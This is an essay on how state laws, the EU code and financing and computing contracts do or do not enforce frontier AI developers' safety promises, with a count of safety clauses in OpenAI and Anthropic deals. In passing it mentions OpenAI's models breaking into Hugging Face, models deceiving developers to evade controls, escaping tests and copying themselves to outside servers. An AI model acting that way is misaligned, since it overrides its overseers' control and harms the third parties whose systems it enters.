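Suppose a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue has promised in its framework not to release a model able to help novices make biological weapons until outside testers have tried and failed to bypass the model's filters. In early March 2028, the testers bypass them easily. On 10 March, the developer rewrites the promise to say that it will consult outside testers "where appropriate", and on 20 March it releases the model.

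If the developer had released the model under the old wording, it would have broken its own framework, and all three states could have sought fines. Because it changed the wording first, it probably avoids them. California requires the developer to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a "material modification", in this case by 9 April, almost three weeks after the release. SB 53 does not define the phrase, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes, but this change would be hard to call immaterial. On the day of the release, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the outside evaluators' involvement, so an attentive reader might notice that something was wrong. California's attorney general could argue that the old promise stayed in force until the developer published the new one, but the statute does not settle that question.

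New York also allows developers 30 days to post a material change with an explanation, according to PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking service. The state's financial services office might by then have made a rule about changes just before a release. Illinois adds an auditor, who would see both versions of the framework and the test results. But the auditor would mainly check whether the developer complied with the law, and may find that it did, because it followed the framework it had on 20 March. The most useful part of the audit would then be its account of what happened, which the public might read months later.

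The EU has the strongest response. If the developer has signed the code, it must send the AI Office its revised framework within five business days, by 17 March, and explain what it changed and why. The AI Act itself also requires the developer to assess and mitigate systemic risks, whatever its framework says. The Commission could demand information, restrict the model in the EU or impose a fine of up to $150 million.

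Investors and customers gain almost nothing from these laws. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalty, and Carahsoft notes that the Illinois act creates no private right to sue. A customer who lost money might sue under California's general law against unfair competition, because SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place, but it is unclear whether a court would accept such a claim. SB 53 also excludes "the loss of value of equity" from property damage, so if news of the broken filters cut the developer's market value by $20 billion, none of that loss would count towards the definition of a catastrophe. An investor could sue if the developer had lied about its testing, but not merely because it had lowered its standards.

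The investor's position depends much more on its contract. If the contract only requires the developer to comply with the law, the investor has no claim, since the developer has probably obeyed the state laws. If the developer had promised to follow its framework as it stood when they signed, the release would be a breach, and the investor could withhold its next instalment if the contract made payment conditional on that promise. A hospital that had bought access to the model would similarly need its own licence to include a promise about testing.

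### Compliance and change-of-law clauses

A compliance clause may not help a lender much even when a developer breaks one of these laws. In loan agreements, a violation often counts as a breach only if it seriously harms the borrower's business or its ability to repay. A $1 million fine is 0.02% of $5 billion, so the lender would struggle to show that a single violation did such harm. Low fines therefore weaken both the laws and the contracts that rely on them. A lender who cared about safety could, for example, write the clause so that any fine under SB 53 counts as a breach, regardless of size.

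Change-of-law clauses matter most in long computing contracts. Suppose a developer has agreed to buy $10 billion of computing power a year and uses 40% of it to train new models. If a new law forbids that training for six months, and the contract excuses payment for computing power the developer can't lawfully use, the developer saves $2 billion. If it pauses training for the same six months because of worrying results in its own tests, it owes the full amount. Because the clause gives relief only when the state compels the pause, a developer worried about its test results might welcome an order to stop.

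None of the three state laws provides for such an order, so for now they affect a computing contract mostly through audit fees and filing costs. Only Anthropic and Amazon can check whether Anthropic's $110 billion promise contains a change-of-law clause. Such clauses can also discourage caution. An investor might reserve the right to withdraw if new regulation delays a product, which would give the developer a financial reason to lobby against the regulation.

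### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

The accord's auditing provisions go further than California's or New York's, but they are voluntary. A signatory that never appoints an auditor breaks no law and pays no fine. Under SB 53, an attorney general can sue a developer for ignoring its safety framework, but the accord gives nobody that power. Safety frameworks had a similar legal status before these laws. A lender could still make the auditor requirement enforceable by including it in the terms of a loan.

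### Whether law makes private covenants unnecessary

A state has two advantages over an investor in enforcing safety promises. It represents the people a dangerous model might hurt, while the investor may profit from a release. It can also bind all large developers at once, so Kaplan's objection to acting alone no longer applies. If the attorney general already enforces the framework, a covenant that repeats it seems to add legal fees but little protection.

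The state laws mostly list the topics a framework must cover and let the developer decide what to promise, as the example of the weakened framework shows, and this undercuts that argument. A developer also complies if it relaxes its safeguards under an exception in its framework, such as a clause about competitors. A covenant can go further by holding the developer to one version of the framework. If Congress displaced SB 53, a covenant that spelled out the law's duties would normally remain in force, while a promise to obey "applicable law" would immediately cover less.

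Some evidence suggests that companies promise less when their promises are enforceable. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. If it is the only framework that counts under SB 53, the Responsible Scaling Policy's pledge to pause was never enforceable in California, and Anthropic owed the state no explanation for dropping it two months later. California could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy also counts, because the statute's definition covers any documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks".

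This is one company's choice, and Stelling and colleagues, who read both documents, say only that the older policy was more comprehensive. But a developer that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to put its strongest promises outside it, and an investor who wants those promises enforced will have to ask for them in a contract.

### Whether law supplies measures and auditors

The laws may instead make private covenants easier to write. This seems likely for covenants that rely on auditors, at least from 2028. An investor could make an instalment conditional on the latest Illinois audit report finding that the developer had substantially complied. An outside auditor would then decide whether the condition was met, and the result would be published, which is not true of any known safety term in AI financing. However, the developer would still choose and pay its auditor, and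 a yearly report could arrive long after the relevant release.

The audit can be no better than the framework, though. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably pass Anthropic on its compliance framework because the document is so undemanding. The laws don't supply the missing measures of danger. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher quotes, thinks legislators are right to hold back because the technology changes too fast for them to define the best standards. Gallagher prefers a comparison with accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a regulator oversees the board, but AI has no such board.

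Drafters can borrow some definitions from the laws, but they should do so carefully. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" under SB 53 require death, injury or catastrophic harm, which is too late for a covenant meant to prevent that harm. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the break-in would count only if the models had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. A covenant that used this definition as its trigger might therefore have missed the break-in. Incident reports to the state are also exempt from California's public records law, so an investor might not hear of one unless the contract requires the developer to send a copy.

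SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations is easier to use in a contract. It is a weak indicator of danger, but an auditor can check it, and it could determine which models a testing covenant covers. California's Department of Technology must review the definition containing this threshold every year, starting by January 2027, and consider whether parties other than the developer can verify it. If a contract refers to the definition "as amended", any update the legislature adopts will apply without the investor having to negotiate it.

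## How many contingencies the contracts specify

The known contracts of OpenAI and Anthropic specify many events that change who pays whom, but few that concern danger. Quantifying that difference requires a rule for what to count, because a single sentence of a contract can cover one event or a dozen.

### A rule for counting

One contingency is one distinct event with a stated consequence. Take an invented clause from an investment agreement:

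> The Investor may withhold the second instalment if (a) a model causes a death, (b) an outside tester reports that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, or (c) any other serious safety incident occurs, unless the Developer withdraws the model within ten days. The Developer shall maintain appropriate safeguards.

Items (a), (b) and (c) are three contingencies, because any one of them lets the investor withhold the money. If the drafter had joined them with "and", they would count as one. The exception is a fourth, because withdrawing the model means the investor has to pay after all. The last sentence is a covenant, but it doesn't count as a contingency because it doesn't specify an event.

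Another reader could reasonably get six contingencies by counting the exception once for each item it applies to. Someone else might get one by treating a serious safety incident as the only event and (a) and (b) as examples of it. The count also ignores how much each item covers, so (c), which includes almost every conceivable accident, counts the same as (a).

Real contracts raise the same problems. Amazon's three $5 billion tranches for Anthropic count as three contingencies if each has its own capacity milestone. Broadcom's agreement with Anthropic provides that "in no event shall any amount drawn on a Note be paid in cash", as Rijo quotes it. This clause counts as zero, even though it contains the word "event", because it applies whatever happens. The Intercept's *AI giants work hand in hand with the Pentagon, contracts reveal* describes a duty in the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies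 to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". This duty also counts as zero, because the companies owe the exercises on a schedule and no event triggers them.

The count excludes fixed dates and rights that a party can use whenever it likes, such as a veto or a free exit. It also excludes the ordinary right to sue for breach of contract, because every contract has it. An event with several consequences counts once.

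A contingency goes in the safety column if the event that triggers it is a harm, a level of AI capability, or a change in who oversees safety or how. The drafters' motives don't matter, so the AGI clause counts even if OpenAI valued it mostly as leverage. This definition is broad, but some cases are still hard to classify. Before Anthropic's listing, its chief executive could break a tied board vote, according to loops. That term would go in the other column because the tie might be over a dangerous model or an office lease.

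### The known agreements

Nobody appears to have published a dataset or hand-coded study of frontier AI contracts. The closest resource is Stanford Law School's Material Contracts Corpus, a searchable collection of more than a million agreements that public companies have filed. It is of limited help because Anthropic has only just begun to file publicly and OpenAI has not. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* uses data on AI contracts from TermScout, which rates such contracts, but it covers what vendors promise their customers about liability and data.

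The counts below are minimums that come from applying the rule to public material, and no outside study has checked them. "None seen" means the visible terms contain no such contingency, and "unknown" means too little is visible to tell. "Full text" means the contract is public, sometimes with redactions, and "via press" means the count relies on reporters' accounts of the contract's text. The last five columns describe a safety contingency if there is one, and otherwise the main commercial contingency.

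| Agreement | Evidence | Safety | Other | Measure | Decider | Consequence | Expiry | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Microsoft, 2019 | Full text, via press | 1 | Unknown | Beats humans at most valuable work | OpenAI's board | No licence to AGI | None known | The parties |
| OpenAI–Microsoft, 2023 | Press report | 1 | Unknown | About $100 billion of potential profit | OpenAI's board, with Microsoft's agreement | Apparently the same | None known | The parties |
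| OpenAI–Microsoft, October 2025 | Summary | 3 | Unknown | Unpublished | Expert panel, for AGI | Exclusivity and revenue share end | Partly 2030 and 2032 | The parties |
| OpenAI–Microsoft, April 2026 | Summary | None seen | 1 | Total paid so far | Company accounts | Revenue share stops at a cap | 2030 | The parties |
| OpenAI's convertible notes, 2024 | Press report | Unknown | 2 | Restructuring within two years | State records | Conversion or refund | Two years | The parties |
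| SoftBank–OpenAI, 2025 | Summary | Unknown | 1 | Restructuring by year-end | State records | Total may fall to $20 billion | End of 2025 | The parties |
| Amazon–OpenAI letter, 2026 | Full text, redacted | Unknown | 5 | Filing for a listing | SEC records | Amazon must buy shares | End of 2028 | The parties |
| OpenAI's certificate and California memorandum, 2025 | Full text | 2 | 4 | "Safety and security issues", undefined | The company's directors | Only the mission counts | None known | Attorney general, large shareholders |
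| OpenAI–Department of War, 2026 | Summary with extracts | 3 | Unknown | What law and policy require | The department first | Bars a use or requires tests | Unknown | OpenAI |
| Anthropic–Department of War, 2025 | Summary in a court order | None seen | Unknown | None: two flat prohibitions | The department first | Breach of contract | Two years | Anthropic |
| Amazon–Anthropic financing | Full text, via press | None seen | 4 | Computing capacity | Unknown | Next $5 billion | Unknown | The parties |
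| Google–Anthropic financing | Full text, via press | None seen | 3 | Revenue, figures blacked out | Unknown | Up to $30 billion more | Unknown | The parties |
| Broadcom–Anthropic notes | Full text, via press | None seen | 1 | Revenue | Unknown | Interest of 13% instead of 9% | Unknown | The parties |
| Anthropic's credit line | Full text, via press | None seen | 3 | Credit ratings | Rating agencies | Interest changes, security ends | Unknown | The parties |
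| Amazon–Anthropic computing | Summary | Unknown | 2 | Money spent | Billing records | Anthropic pays any shortfall | April 2036 | The parties |
| SpaceX–Anthropic computing | Summary and Musk's post | 1, if the post is accurate | 1 | None for harm | Presumably SpaceX | SpaceX takes back its chips | Unknown | The parties |
| Anthropic's charter, trust and founder agreements | Full text, via press | 1 | 6 | Who holds the trust's share | Unknown | Public purpose still binds directors | None known | Shareholders |

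The three contingencies counted for October 2025 are the arrival of AGI, the capability criteria for open-weight models, and the computing thresholds that would apply if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI. The two in OpenAI's certificate and memorandum are a decision that raises a safety issue and a material change to the authority of the Safety and Security Committee. The committee's much more important power to halt a release is not counted, because no event has to occur before the committee can use it. Google's three are its revenue targets, its ownership cap, and an option to buy $10 billion of shares alongside the listing, which Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports.

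The table has 11 safety contingencies, or 12 with Musk's, and 33 others. Five of the 11 were in versions of the Microsoft contract that the companies have since replaced. The figure of 33 is certainly far too low, because a single ordinary credit agreement can list a dozen events of default. A safety trigger in one of Anthropic's filed contracts would probably have made the news, whereas routine default clauses are rarely reported. The true ratio of other contingencies to safety contingencies is therefore probably higher than three to one.

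Apart from the clause that Musk described, no known agreement still in force states what happens if a model hurts someone or fails a safety test. Anthropic's drafters did provide for less serious events. For example, Rijo found that employees who join a rival lose their special voting shares.

Several of the commercial triggers rely on facts from outsiders, such as rating agencies and state registries. The only outside body assigned to judge a safety trigger was the expert panel of October 2025, which never had a declaration of AGI to verify. Numerical measures are also scarce. The 2023 profit test used one, and the computing thresholds presumably did too, but neither number measures danger.

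Only conditional limits count as contingencies, so a higher count does not mean more protection. OpenAI's contract with the Department of War has three safety contingencies because its limits are conditional, while Anthropic's two unconditional prohibitions are not counted.

### Venture capital contracts and loans

The contracts that venture capital firms sign when they buy stakes in young companies are a benchmark for how many contingencies are normal. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Stromberg, 2003) examines contracts signed between 1986 and 1999 for 213 rounds of investment by 14 such firms in 119 companies. It records which rights in each round depended on which kinds of event. The rights included shares of the profits, votes, board seats and the release of money the investors had promised.

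They recorded whether a round had each type of contingency, not how many it had. This avoids most disagreements over counting, since the readers who found one, four and six contingencies in the invented clause would all have answered "yes".

| Event on which some right depended | Share of rounds |
|---|---|
| Missed dividend or failure to buy back shares | 27.7% |
| Later sale of shares, or their market value | 21.1% |
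| Financial performance, such as revenue | 17.4% |
| An action, such as hiring a chief executive | 11.3% |
| Non-financial performance, such as approval of a drug | 8.9% |
| Any contingency, including whether the founder stays | 72.8% |

The total depends on which terms are counted. Without terms about the founder staying, it drops to 52.6%. Kaplan and Stromberg also left out clauses that automatically convert the investors' shares into ordinary shares when the company lists at a high enough price. About 95% of rounds had such a clause, so including them would have raised the total to at least about 95%.

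By the same yes-or-no measure, all ten financing and computing contracts in the table whose commercial terms are visible contain a contingency. Several of them became public because they had a striking condition, so the comparison overstates how common contingencies are in AI contracts. The difference in staged payment is harder to dismiss. Investors made some of their money depend on later events in 14.6% of the venture rounds, but in four of the six AI financings. But the venture rounds were much smaller, with a median commitment of $4.5 million, and an investor promising $35 billion has more reason to hold some of it back.

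Most safety triggers would count as contingencies on non-financial performance, which were also the rarest kind in the venture contracts. Investors did write some non-financial triggers, though, and not all of them were precise. One company's employees received shares when it released a second major version of its product with "significant new functionality", and a founder earned options once enough customers had bought the product and liked it.

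In 18% of the venture rounds, the investors' side could also gain or lose voting control depending on later events. In one, the investors got a majority of the board if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. An AI company could similarly give its safety committee extra board seats if a model escaped from a test. No known contract does this, and Anthropic's founder sunset moves control only when founders leave.

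Kaplan and Stromberg's sample is also biased. They had relationships with the 14 firms that supplied the contracts, only five of those firms are known to have handed over a complete set of deals, and the contracts cover 59% of the companies' rounds. But the firms didn't choose contracts for being newsworthy, and that kind of selection is the main problem with the AI table.

Banks go further in restricting how borrowers spend money. In *Creditor Control Rights and Firm Investment Policy* (2009), Nini, Smith and Sufi examined 3,720 loan agreements between banks and listed American companies and found that 32% limited capital expenditure, which is spending on assets such as buildings and equipment. Banks were more likely to insist on a limit as the borrower's credit got worse. Such a covenant would slow the growth of a developer that builds its own data centres, without requiring a definition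 of a dangerous model. But the bank would be protecting its loan, and would presumably waive the limit for a profitable expansion.

Counts of contingencies taken at signing also go out of date. Roberts and Sufi, in *Renegotiation of Financial Contracts* (2009), found that the parties renegotiated over 90% of long-term loans before maturity, rarely because of a default. OpenAI and Microsoft were not unusual in rewriting their contract three times in seven years.

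### Ordinary technology contracts

AI companies' customers and suppliers have also been slow to write such terms. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) searched the company's database of precedents for AI-specific terms in publicly filed agreements. It found them only rarely in more than 670 agreements for technology services and development signed since the start of 2023.

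This is useful evidence because nobody selected the agreements for being about AI. But many may concern technology that involves little AI, and most routine contracts are missing. "AI-specific" is also much broader than safety, and would include a term about who owns a chatbot's output.

In late 2024, Steve Charkoudian and Omer Tene, partners at the law firm Goodwin, gave almost the opposite impression. Writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they described lawyers negotiating "a dizzying array of potential contingencies" in AI deals. Both accounts can be right, because theirs probably reflects clients who had come to them about AI, while Bloomberg Law searched technology contracts in general.

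Most of the contingencies Charkoudian and Tene describe concern copyright, personal data, bias and liability. In a model contract for venture investments, updated in October 2024, the company confirms that it used generative AI lawfully and put no trade secrets into prompts that might train someone else's model. These are statements of fact at signing, so they don't count as contingencies under the counting rule.

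One term that some customers ask for does count as a safety contingency. It requires the supplier to notify them of any issue affecting the "reliability, safety or security" of the AI system. The triggering event is vague, but the consequence is clear and takes the supplier little effort. Terms like this may mean that customer licences contain more safety contingencies than the financing contracts, though few of those licences are public.

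### Whether control or law replaces written terms

In the table, OpenAI's agreements contain ten safety contingencies and Anthropic's contain one, or two if Musk's is included. This is the opposite of what one would expect if non-profit control stood in for written terms.

Similarly, Kaplan and Stromberg found that venture capitalists who held a majority of the votes and the board seats were more likely to tie the founder's shares and the release of money to milestones. An investor who worries about a company may well want both control and contingent terms. OpenAI's early leaders may likewise have wanted both when they kept AGI out of Microsoft's licence.

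The changes over time at OpenAI don't settle whether written safety terms take the place of non-profit control. When the non-profit's authority narrowed in October 2025, the number of safety contingencies in the Microsoft contract rose from one to three, which is consistent with that idea. Six months later none were visible, although the non-profit had not regained any power.

The evidence fits slightly better with the idea that a legal mandate replaces safety contingencies in contracts. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and no financing contract known to have been signed since then has a visible safety contingency. OpenAI's contract with the Department of War has three, but it is in an area that SB 53 largely doesn't cover. There are simpler explanations, though. Microsoft wanted certainty about its revenue, which has nothing to do with SB 53, and OpenAI negotiated its military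 terms during a public dispute over the uses those terms cover.

This comparison cannot establish cause because the table includes only two developers. If control had no effect, OpenAI would still have ranked ahead of Anthropic about half the time by chance. The two also differ in almost everything else that might matter, including their founders, their investors and the years in which they signed. Kaplan and Stromberg had 119 companies, so they could compare them while holding industry, location and venture firm constant.

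The agreements are also not independent of one another. Four of the 17 rows are versions of one contract, and they account for half of OpenAI's ten safety contingencies. Anthropic had to file routine contracts as well as unusual ones, whereas many of OpenAI's terms became public through leaks, a lawsuit and announcements, which are more likely to reveal unusual clauses. If OpenAI filed its contracts, the commercial count would surely rise sharply, but the safety count might not change.

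## Why drafters leave safety terms vague

Anthropic's charter uses precise terms for the departure of its founders and vague terms for its public purpose. Lawyers who draft takeover agreements have mixed precise and vague terms in this way for decades, so scholars have had much longer to study the results in takeovers than in AI companies' contracts.

When the drug company Pfizer agreed to buy Wyeth in 2009, Wyeth promised that before the sale closed it would not start any capital project costing over $50 million or hire anyone at a base salary of $215,000 or more. Pfizer could eventually end the deal by paying $4.5 billion. The clause that lets a buyer refuse to close after a "material adverse change" is much vaguer, in this agreement and in most others. Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, find this odd, because a fall in revenue or share price would be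 easy to specify and check. A few drafters do use such a number. The buyers of Goodman Global had to close only if the company earned at least $255 million in 2007. After the attacks of September 2001, and again after the financial crisis of 2008, commentators predicted that more drafters would do the same, but takeover clauses stayed vague both times.

*Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2002) distinguishes two ways a contract can be incomplete. A contract is *rigid* if the parties' duties stay the same when circumstances change, and it leaves *discretion* if it doesn't specify those duties in enough detail. Anthropic's minimum payment to Amazon looks rigid, since no known exception covers a pause for safety, while a promise of "appropriate safeguards" leaves discretion. The reasons drafters write rigid terms may not explain why they leave other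 terms vague.

### The cost of writing, reading and thinking

The simplest explanation for vague safety terms is that detail costs money. *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2008) assumes that a contract's cost is proportional to the amount of detail in it. The parties then add a detail only if it is worth more to them than it costs, so they should cover likely and expensive events and skip the rest. Parties who deal with each other for years can also write a series of short contracts as events unfold, instead of one long contract that covers everything. OpenAI and Microsoft did something like this when they rewrote their agreement three times.

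Rasmusen (2001), in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*, argues that the cost of reading the other side's proposals matters as much as the cost of writing a contract, since a party must study each new clause for traps. Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, adds the cost of thinking through what might happen and what a covenant would then imply.

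Lawyers' fees alone cannot explain why the AI contracts leave safety terms vague. If Amazon and OpenAI had spent an extra $10 million on a safety clause, that would have been about 0.03% of Amazon's $35 billion commitment. The drafters also provided for some remote events, such as the departure of five of Anthropic's seven founders. Claire Hill, a law professor whom Choi and Triantis quote, has noticed that business contracts in general often cover remote events and omit more likely ones.

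The effort of working out precise terms is a more plausible explanation. A lawyer can copy a debt covenant from the last deal, but defining a trigger for dangerous capability requires scientists, and the two sides' scientists may disagree.

*Contractibility Design*, a working paper by Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025), gives a reason why a bigger deal may not justify more detailed drafting. In its model, a buyer pays a contractor for effort and can fine the contractor only for a breach the buyer can prove. The buyer must therefore decide beforehand which levels of effort the contract will distinguish. As the levels get narrower, the gain from splitting one in two shrinks at least as fast as the cube of its width, while the drafting cost shrinks only with the square.

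Suppose splitting a level of width 1 gains $8 million and costs $1 million. At half that width, the gain is $1 million and the cost is $250,000. At an eighth, both are about $16,000, and any further split costs more than it gains. The buyer therefore stops at a limited number of levels even if drafting is very cheap. A more valuable deal need not have more levels, because the total value of effort can rise while the gain from fine-tuning it stays the same. Enforcement costs alone don't limit the number of levels, even if they are large, because the buyer pays them only for what the contractor actually does and accounts for them when choosing what to ask for.

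Frontier safety frameworks have few categories, as the model predicts. OpenAI's sorts dangerous capabilities into only two levels, "High" and "Critical". But a contract can have few categories and still define them exactly. California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations divides AI models into two groups, and anyone with the training records can tell which group an AI model belongs to. The model therefore explains why there are few categories better than it explains why their terms are left undefined. It also applies to commercial terms, yet most of those are exact.

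AI may eventually test these theories by making drafting almost free. Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, reasons that contracts should then become more complete if Corrao and colleagues are right, but he also sees obstacles, including the need for evidence that a court will accept. The companies that make the best drafting tools have so far shown no sign of using them to write exact safety terms, which suggests that the work of drafting was not the main obstacle to precision.

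### Drafting now or litigating later

A vague term also moves costs from drafting to a possible lawsuit. In *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, Scott and Triantis compare promising a widget that weighs ten pounds with promising one of "merchantable quality". A court can enforce the first promise by finding out what the widget weighed, but for the second it must also decide which features matter and how much, and each side will bring evidence on all of them. This is expensive, but the parties pay for it only if a dispute arises and they fail to settle. By then the court will also know what went wrong, which the parties could only guess at when they signed.

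The following figures are invented. An investor and a developer want a clause that lets the investor block the release of a dangerous model, and they think there is a 5% chance of such a model appearing. A precise clause costs $5 million to draft and has a 3% chance of misfiring, for instance by blocking a safe model, which would cost $200 million. A vague clause costs $1 million to draft, but the two will spend $60 million on litigation if a dangerous model appears. Such a model would also do $1 billion of damage to outsiders. The precise clause would always prevent this damage, but litigation over the vague one would come too late half the time.

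| Expected cost | Precise clause | Vague clause |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | $5 million | $1 million |
| Misfires | $6 million | None |
| Litigation | None | $3 million |
| Total for the two signatories | $11 million | $4 million |
| Damage to outsiders | None | $25 million |
| Total for everyone | $11 million | $29 million |

The signatories save $7 million by choosing the vague clause. The risk of a misfire contributes more to this saving than the extra drafting does. They might therefore reject a precise clause even if a lawyer drafted it for free, because it would still cost them $6 million, compared with $4 million for the vague one. The vague clause remains cheaper until the chance of a dangerous model reaches one in six.

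The history of the AGI clause fits the trade-off between vague and precise terms fairly well, since OpenAI and Microsoft made the clause more elaborate as AGI came to seem closer. But the trade-off doesn't explain why they later deleted it. It assumes that the parties want the protection enough to accept the drawbacks of either a vague or a precise term, and by 2026 neither company did.

Scott and Triantis also predict which terms will be exact. Parties should name a measure in advance if it will remain a good one whatever happens, and leave the choice to a court if the right measure depends on later events. This is the best account so far of why commercial and safety terms differ. Revenue will mean much the same in 2030 as it does now, but the best test for a dangerous model in 2030 probably doesn't exist yet. The account doesn't explain why OpenAI and Microsoft could write a numerical threshold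 for computing power, one of the measures that go out of date fastest, unless they expected the term to matter only briefly.

Scott and Triantis would expect drafters to use vague terms more often if litigation became cheaper and courts more accurate. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman tested whether AI could help judges fill gaps in contracts. They hid a negotiated term in real contracts and tested how well people and language models could predict it from the rest. Lay readers were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time, and language models 88% of the time. The models' success rate fell to about 60% when the parties had chosen an unusual term. Almost any safety trigger in a financing contract would be unusual, so neither investors nor developers should rely on a judge with a language model to reconstruct one.

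### The loss to outsiders

In the worked example, choosing the vague clause saves the signatories $7 million but raises the total cost to everyone by $18 million. This can happen even if both companies act in good faith. They have compared their own costs correctly, and the people the model might hurt were not at the negotiation.

Economists who call a vague contract efficient usually mean efficient for its parties, as Aghion and Bolton did. Leaving out everyone else is harmless in a takeover if the losses from a bad clause fall mostly on the buyer and the seller, but it is a serious omission for a safety term, whose failure can harm people outside the contract.

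The signatories would switch to the precise clause if they expected to be liable for more than 28% of the outsiders' loss, because it would then be cheaper for them too. They may expect to pay much less, because victims may be unable to prove which model harmed them, and a company that has caused an enormous disaster may go bankrupt before it has compensated everyone.

The result depends on how well the precise clause works. If it failed to prevent the damage 36% of the time, the two clauses would cost everyone the same. Misfires can also hurt outsiders, for example by delaying a model that would have helped doctors. An average loss to outsiders of $600 million per misfire would cancel the precise clause's advantage. The example shows that the signatories and the public can be better off under different clauses, but not that a precise clause is always better for the public.

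### Events that are hard to foresee or prove

Drafters may leave out an event because they never thought of it. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Mechanism Design under Unawareness*, distinguish this from a lack of information. A developer who wonders whether its model is deceiving the testers lacks information, whereas one who has never imagined that a model could deceive anyone cannot write a clause about it.

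People in this position can still commit to a general aim and add the details later. In Pram and Schipper's example of a complex project, one bidder has thought of items *a* and *b*, and another has thought of *b* and *c*. A mediator tells both bidders about all three items, and they revise their bids to include what they had missed. Choi and Triantis note that contract drafters can deal with the same problem by adding a catch-all phrase to a list of specific events.

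Unforeseen dangers do not seem to be the main obstacle to drafting safety terms. If they were, the AI contracts should contain many catch-all safety terms, but hardly any are visible in the financing agreements, and the one Musk described may not exist. The main dangers were also foreseen. Altman proposed a "second key" for dangerous releases in 2015, and the companies' frameworks discuss weapons and cyberattacks at length. A lack of foresight can explain why the contracts omit details, such as how a model might escape from a test, but not why they have no term about escape at all.

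Other events are foreseeable but hard to prove. Scott and Triantis call a fact non-verifiable if proving it at trial would cost more than the clause is worth as an incentive. Economists usually expect parties to leave such facts out of their contracts. Bernheim and Whinston showed in 1998 that the parties may then do better to leave out some *verifiable* matters as well. They called this strategic ambiguity. *More is Less* (Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart, 2023) gives the example of a buyer and seller who fix a price but not a quantity. The seller can't prove or promise good quality, but has a reason to provide it because the buyer will then order more.

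A similar arrangement could work for safety. Suppose careful testing would cost a developer $50 million, and its investor can see whether it tests but cannot prove it. Further funding would be worth $200 million to the developer. If the investor has already promised the money, the developer saves $50 million by skipping the tests. If the investor is free to refuse and funds only careful developers, the developer is $150 million better off by testing. This requires the investor to decide after seeing what the developer did. Dütting, Feldman and Rashti (2025) explain in *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* that in Bernheim and Whinston's model, an incomplete contract can be better when the parties act in turn, though a complete one is good enough when they act simultaneously.

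Some known terms give an investor or supplier discretion. Amazon could choose whether to buy OpenAI's shares early, and SpaceX can take back its chips on 90 days' notice after the initial period. But this discretion protects the public only if the investor or supplier would use it to punish carelessness, and the rest of their terms reward them for growth.

Difficulty of proof also can't explain why so few contracts mention accidents. OpenAI has published an account of how its models broke into Hugging Face, and a judge could have used that account to decide whether a break-in had occurred. A clause that let an investor withhold money after any such intrusion would be about as easy to enforce as a revenue target, but no known financing contract contains one.

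### Signals and grievances

A party may also keep quiet about a risk for fear of what the other side would infer. Kathryn Spier developed this idea in a 1992 paper. A familiar example is that someone who proposes a prenuptial agreement may appear to expect a divorce. Similarly, an investor might believe there is a 5% chance of an accident that would cost it $2 billion. If the developer's request for an accident clause raised that estimate to 20%, the investor would value the investment $300 million lower. An honest developer with an ordinary level of risk might then stay silent like everyone else, and the investor would learn nothing from that.

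Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart doubt that this is a complete explanation, because private information normally distorts a term without removing it. For example, low-risk people may buy less insurance to prove that their risk is low, but they still buy some. Spier also had to assume a fixed cost of writing or enforcing each clause to explain why a term would disappear altogether. Choi and Triantis object that parties to takeovers negotiate in detail over what happens if the deal collapses, so they are evidently willing to discuss failure. The terms they leave vague are mostly those describing the events that would cause the collapse.

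Signalling explains even less in Anthropic's case, because the company has already warned every potential buyer of its shares that its models may take harmful actions. A general accident clause would add little to that warning, but a specific one might still reveal something. If a developer insisted on a clause about models that copy themselves to other companies' servers, the investor would want to know what the developer had seen in its tests.

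The people who negotiate a deal also have their own interests. Investment bankers often get paid only if the parties sign, and managers may have moved to another firm before any dispute begins. A lawyer who proposes unusual wording immediately makes extra work for everybody and may get no credit if it prevents a lawsuit years later. Loose wording also lets each side read a clause as it prefers. Under OpenAI's contract with the Department of War, for example, OpenAI could announce red lines while the department had its "all lawful purposes" wording. Still, Choi and Triantis point out that the largest deals attract close scrutiny, which should limit how far bankers and lawyers can serve their own interests.

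Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart's own explanation is that a clause about one event can cause trouble when a different event occurs. In their model, the parties renegotiate when something happens that the contract doesn't cover, and each feels entitled to somewhat more than half of the gain. A party that gets less than that *shades*, meaning it keeps to the letter of the contract but withholds the cooperation the other side hoped for. A developer could shade by running every test it promised but not volunteering what the tests missed.

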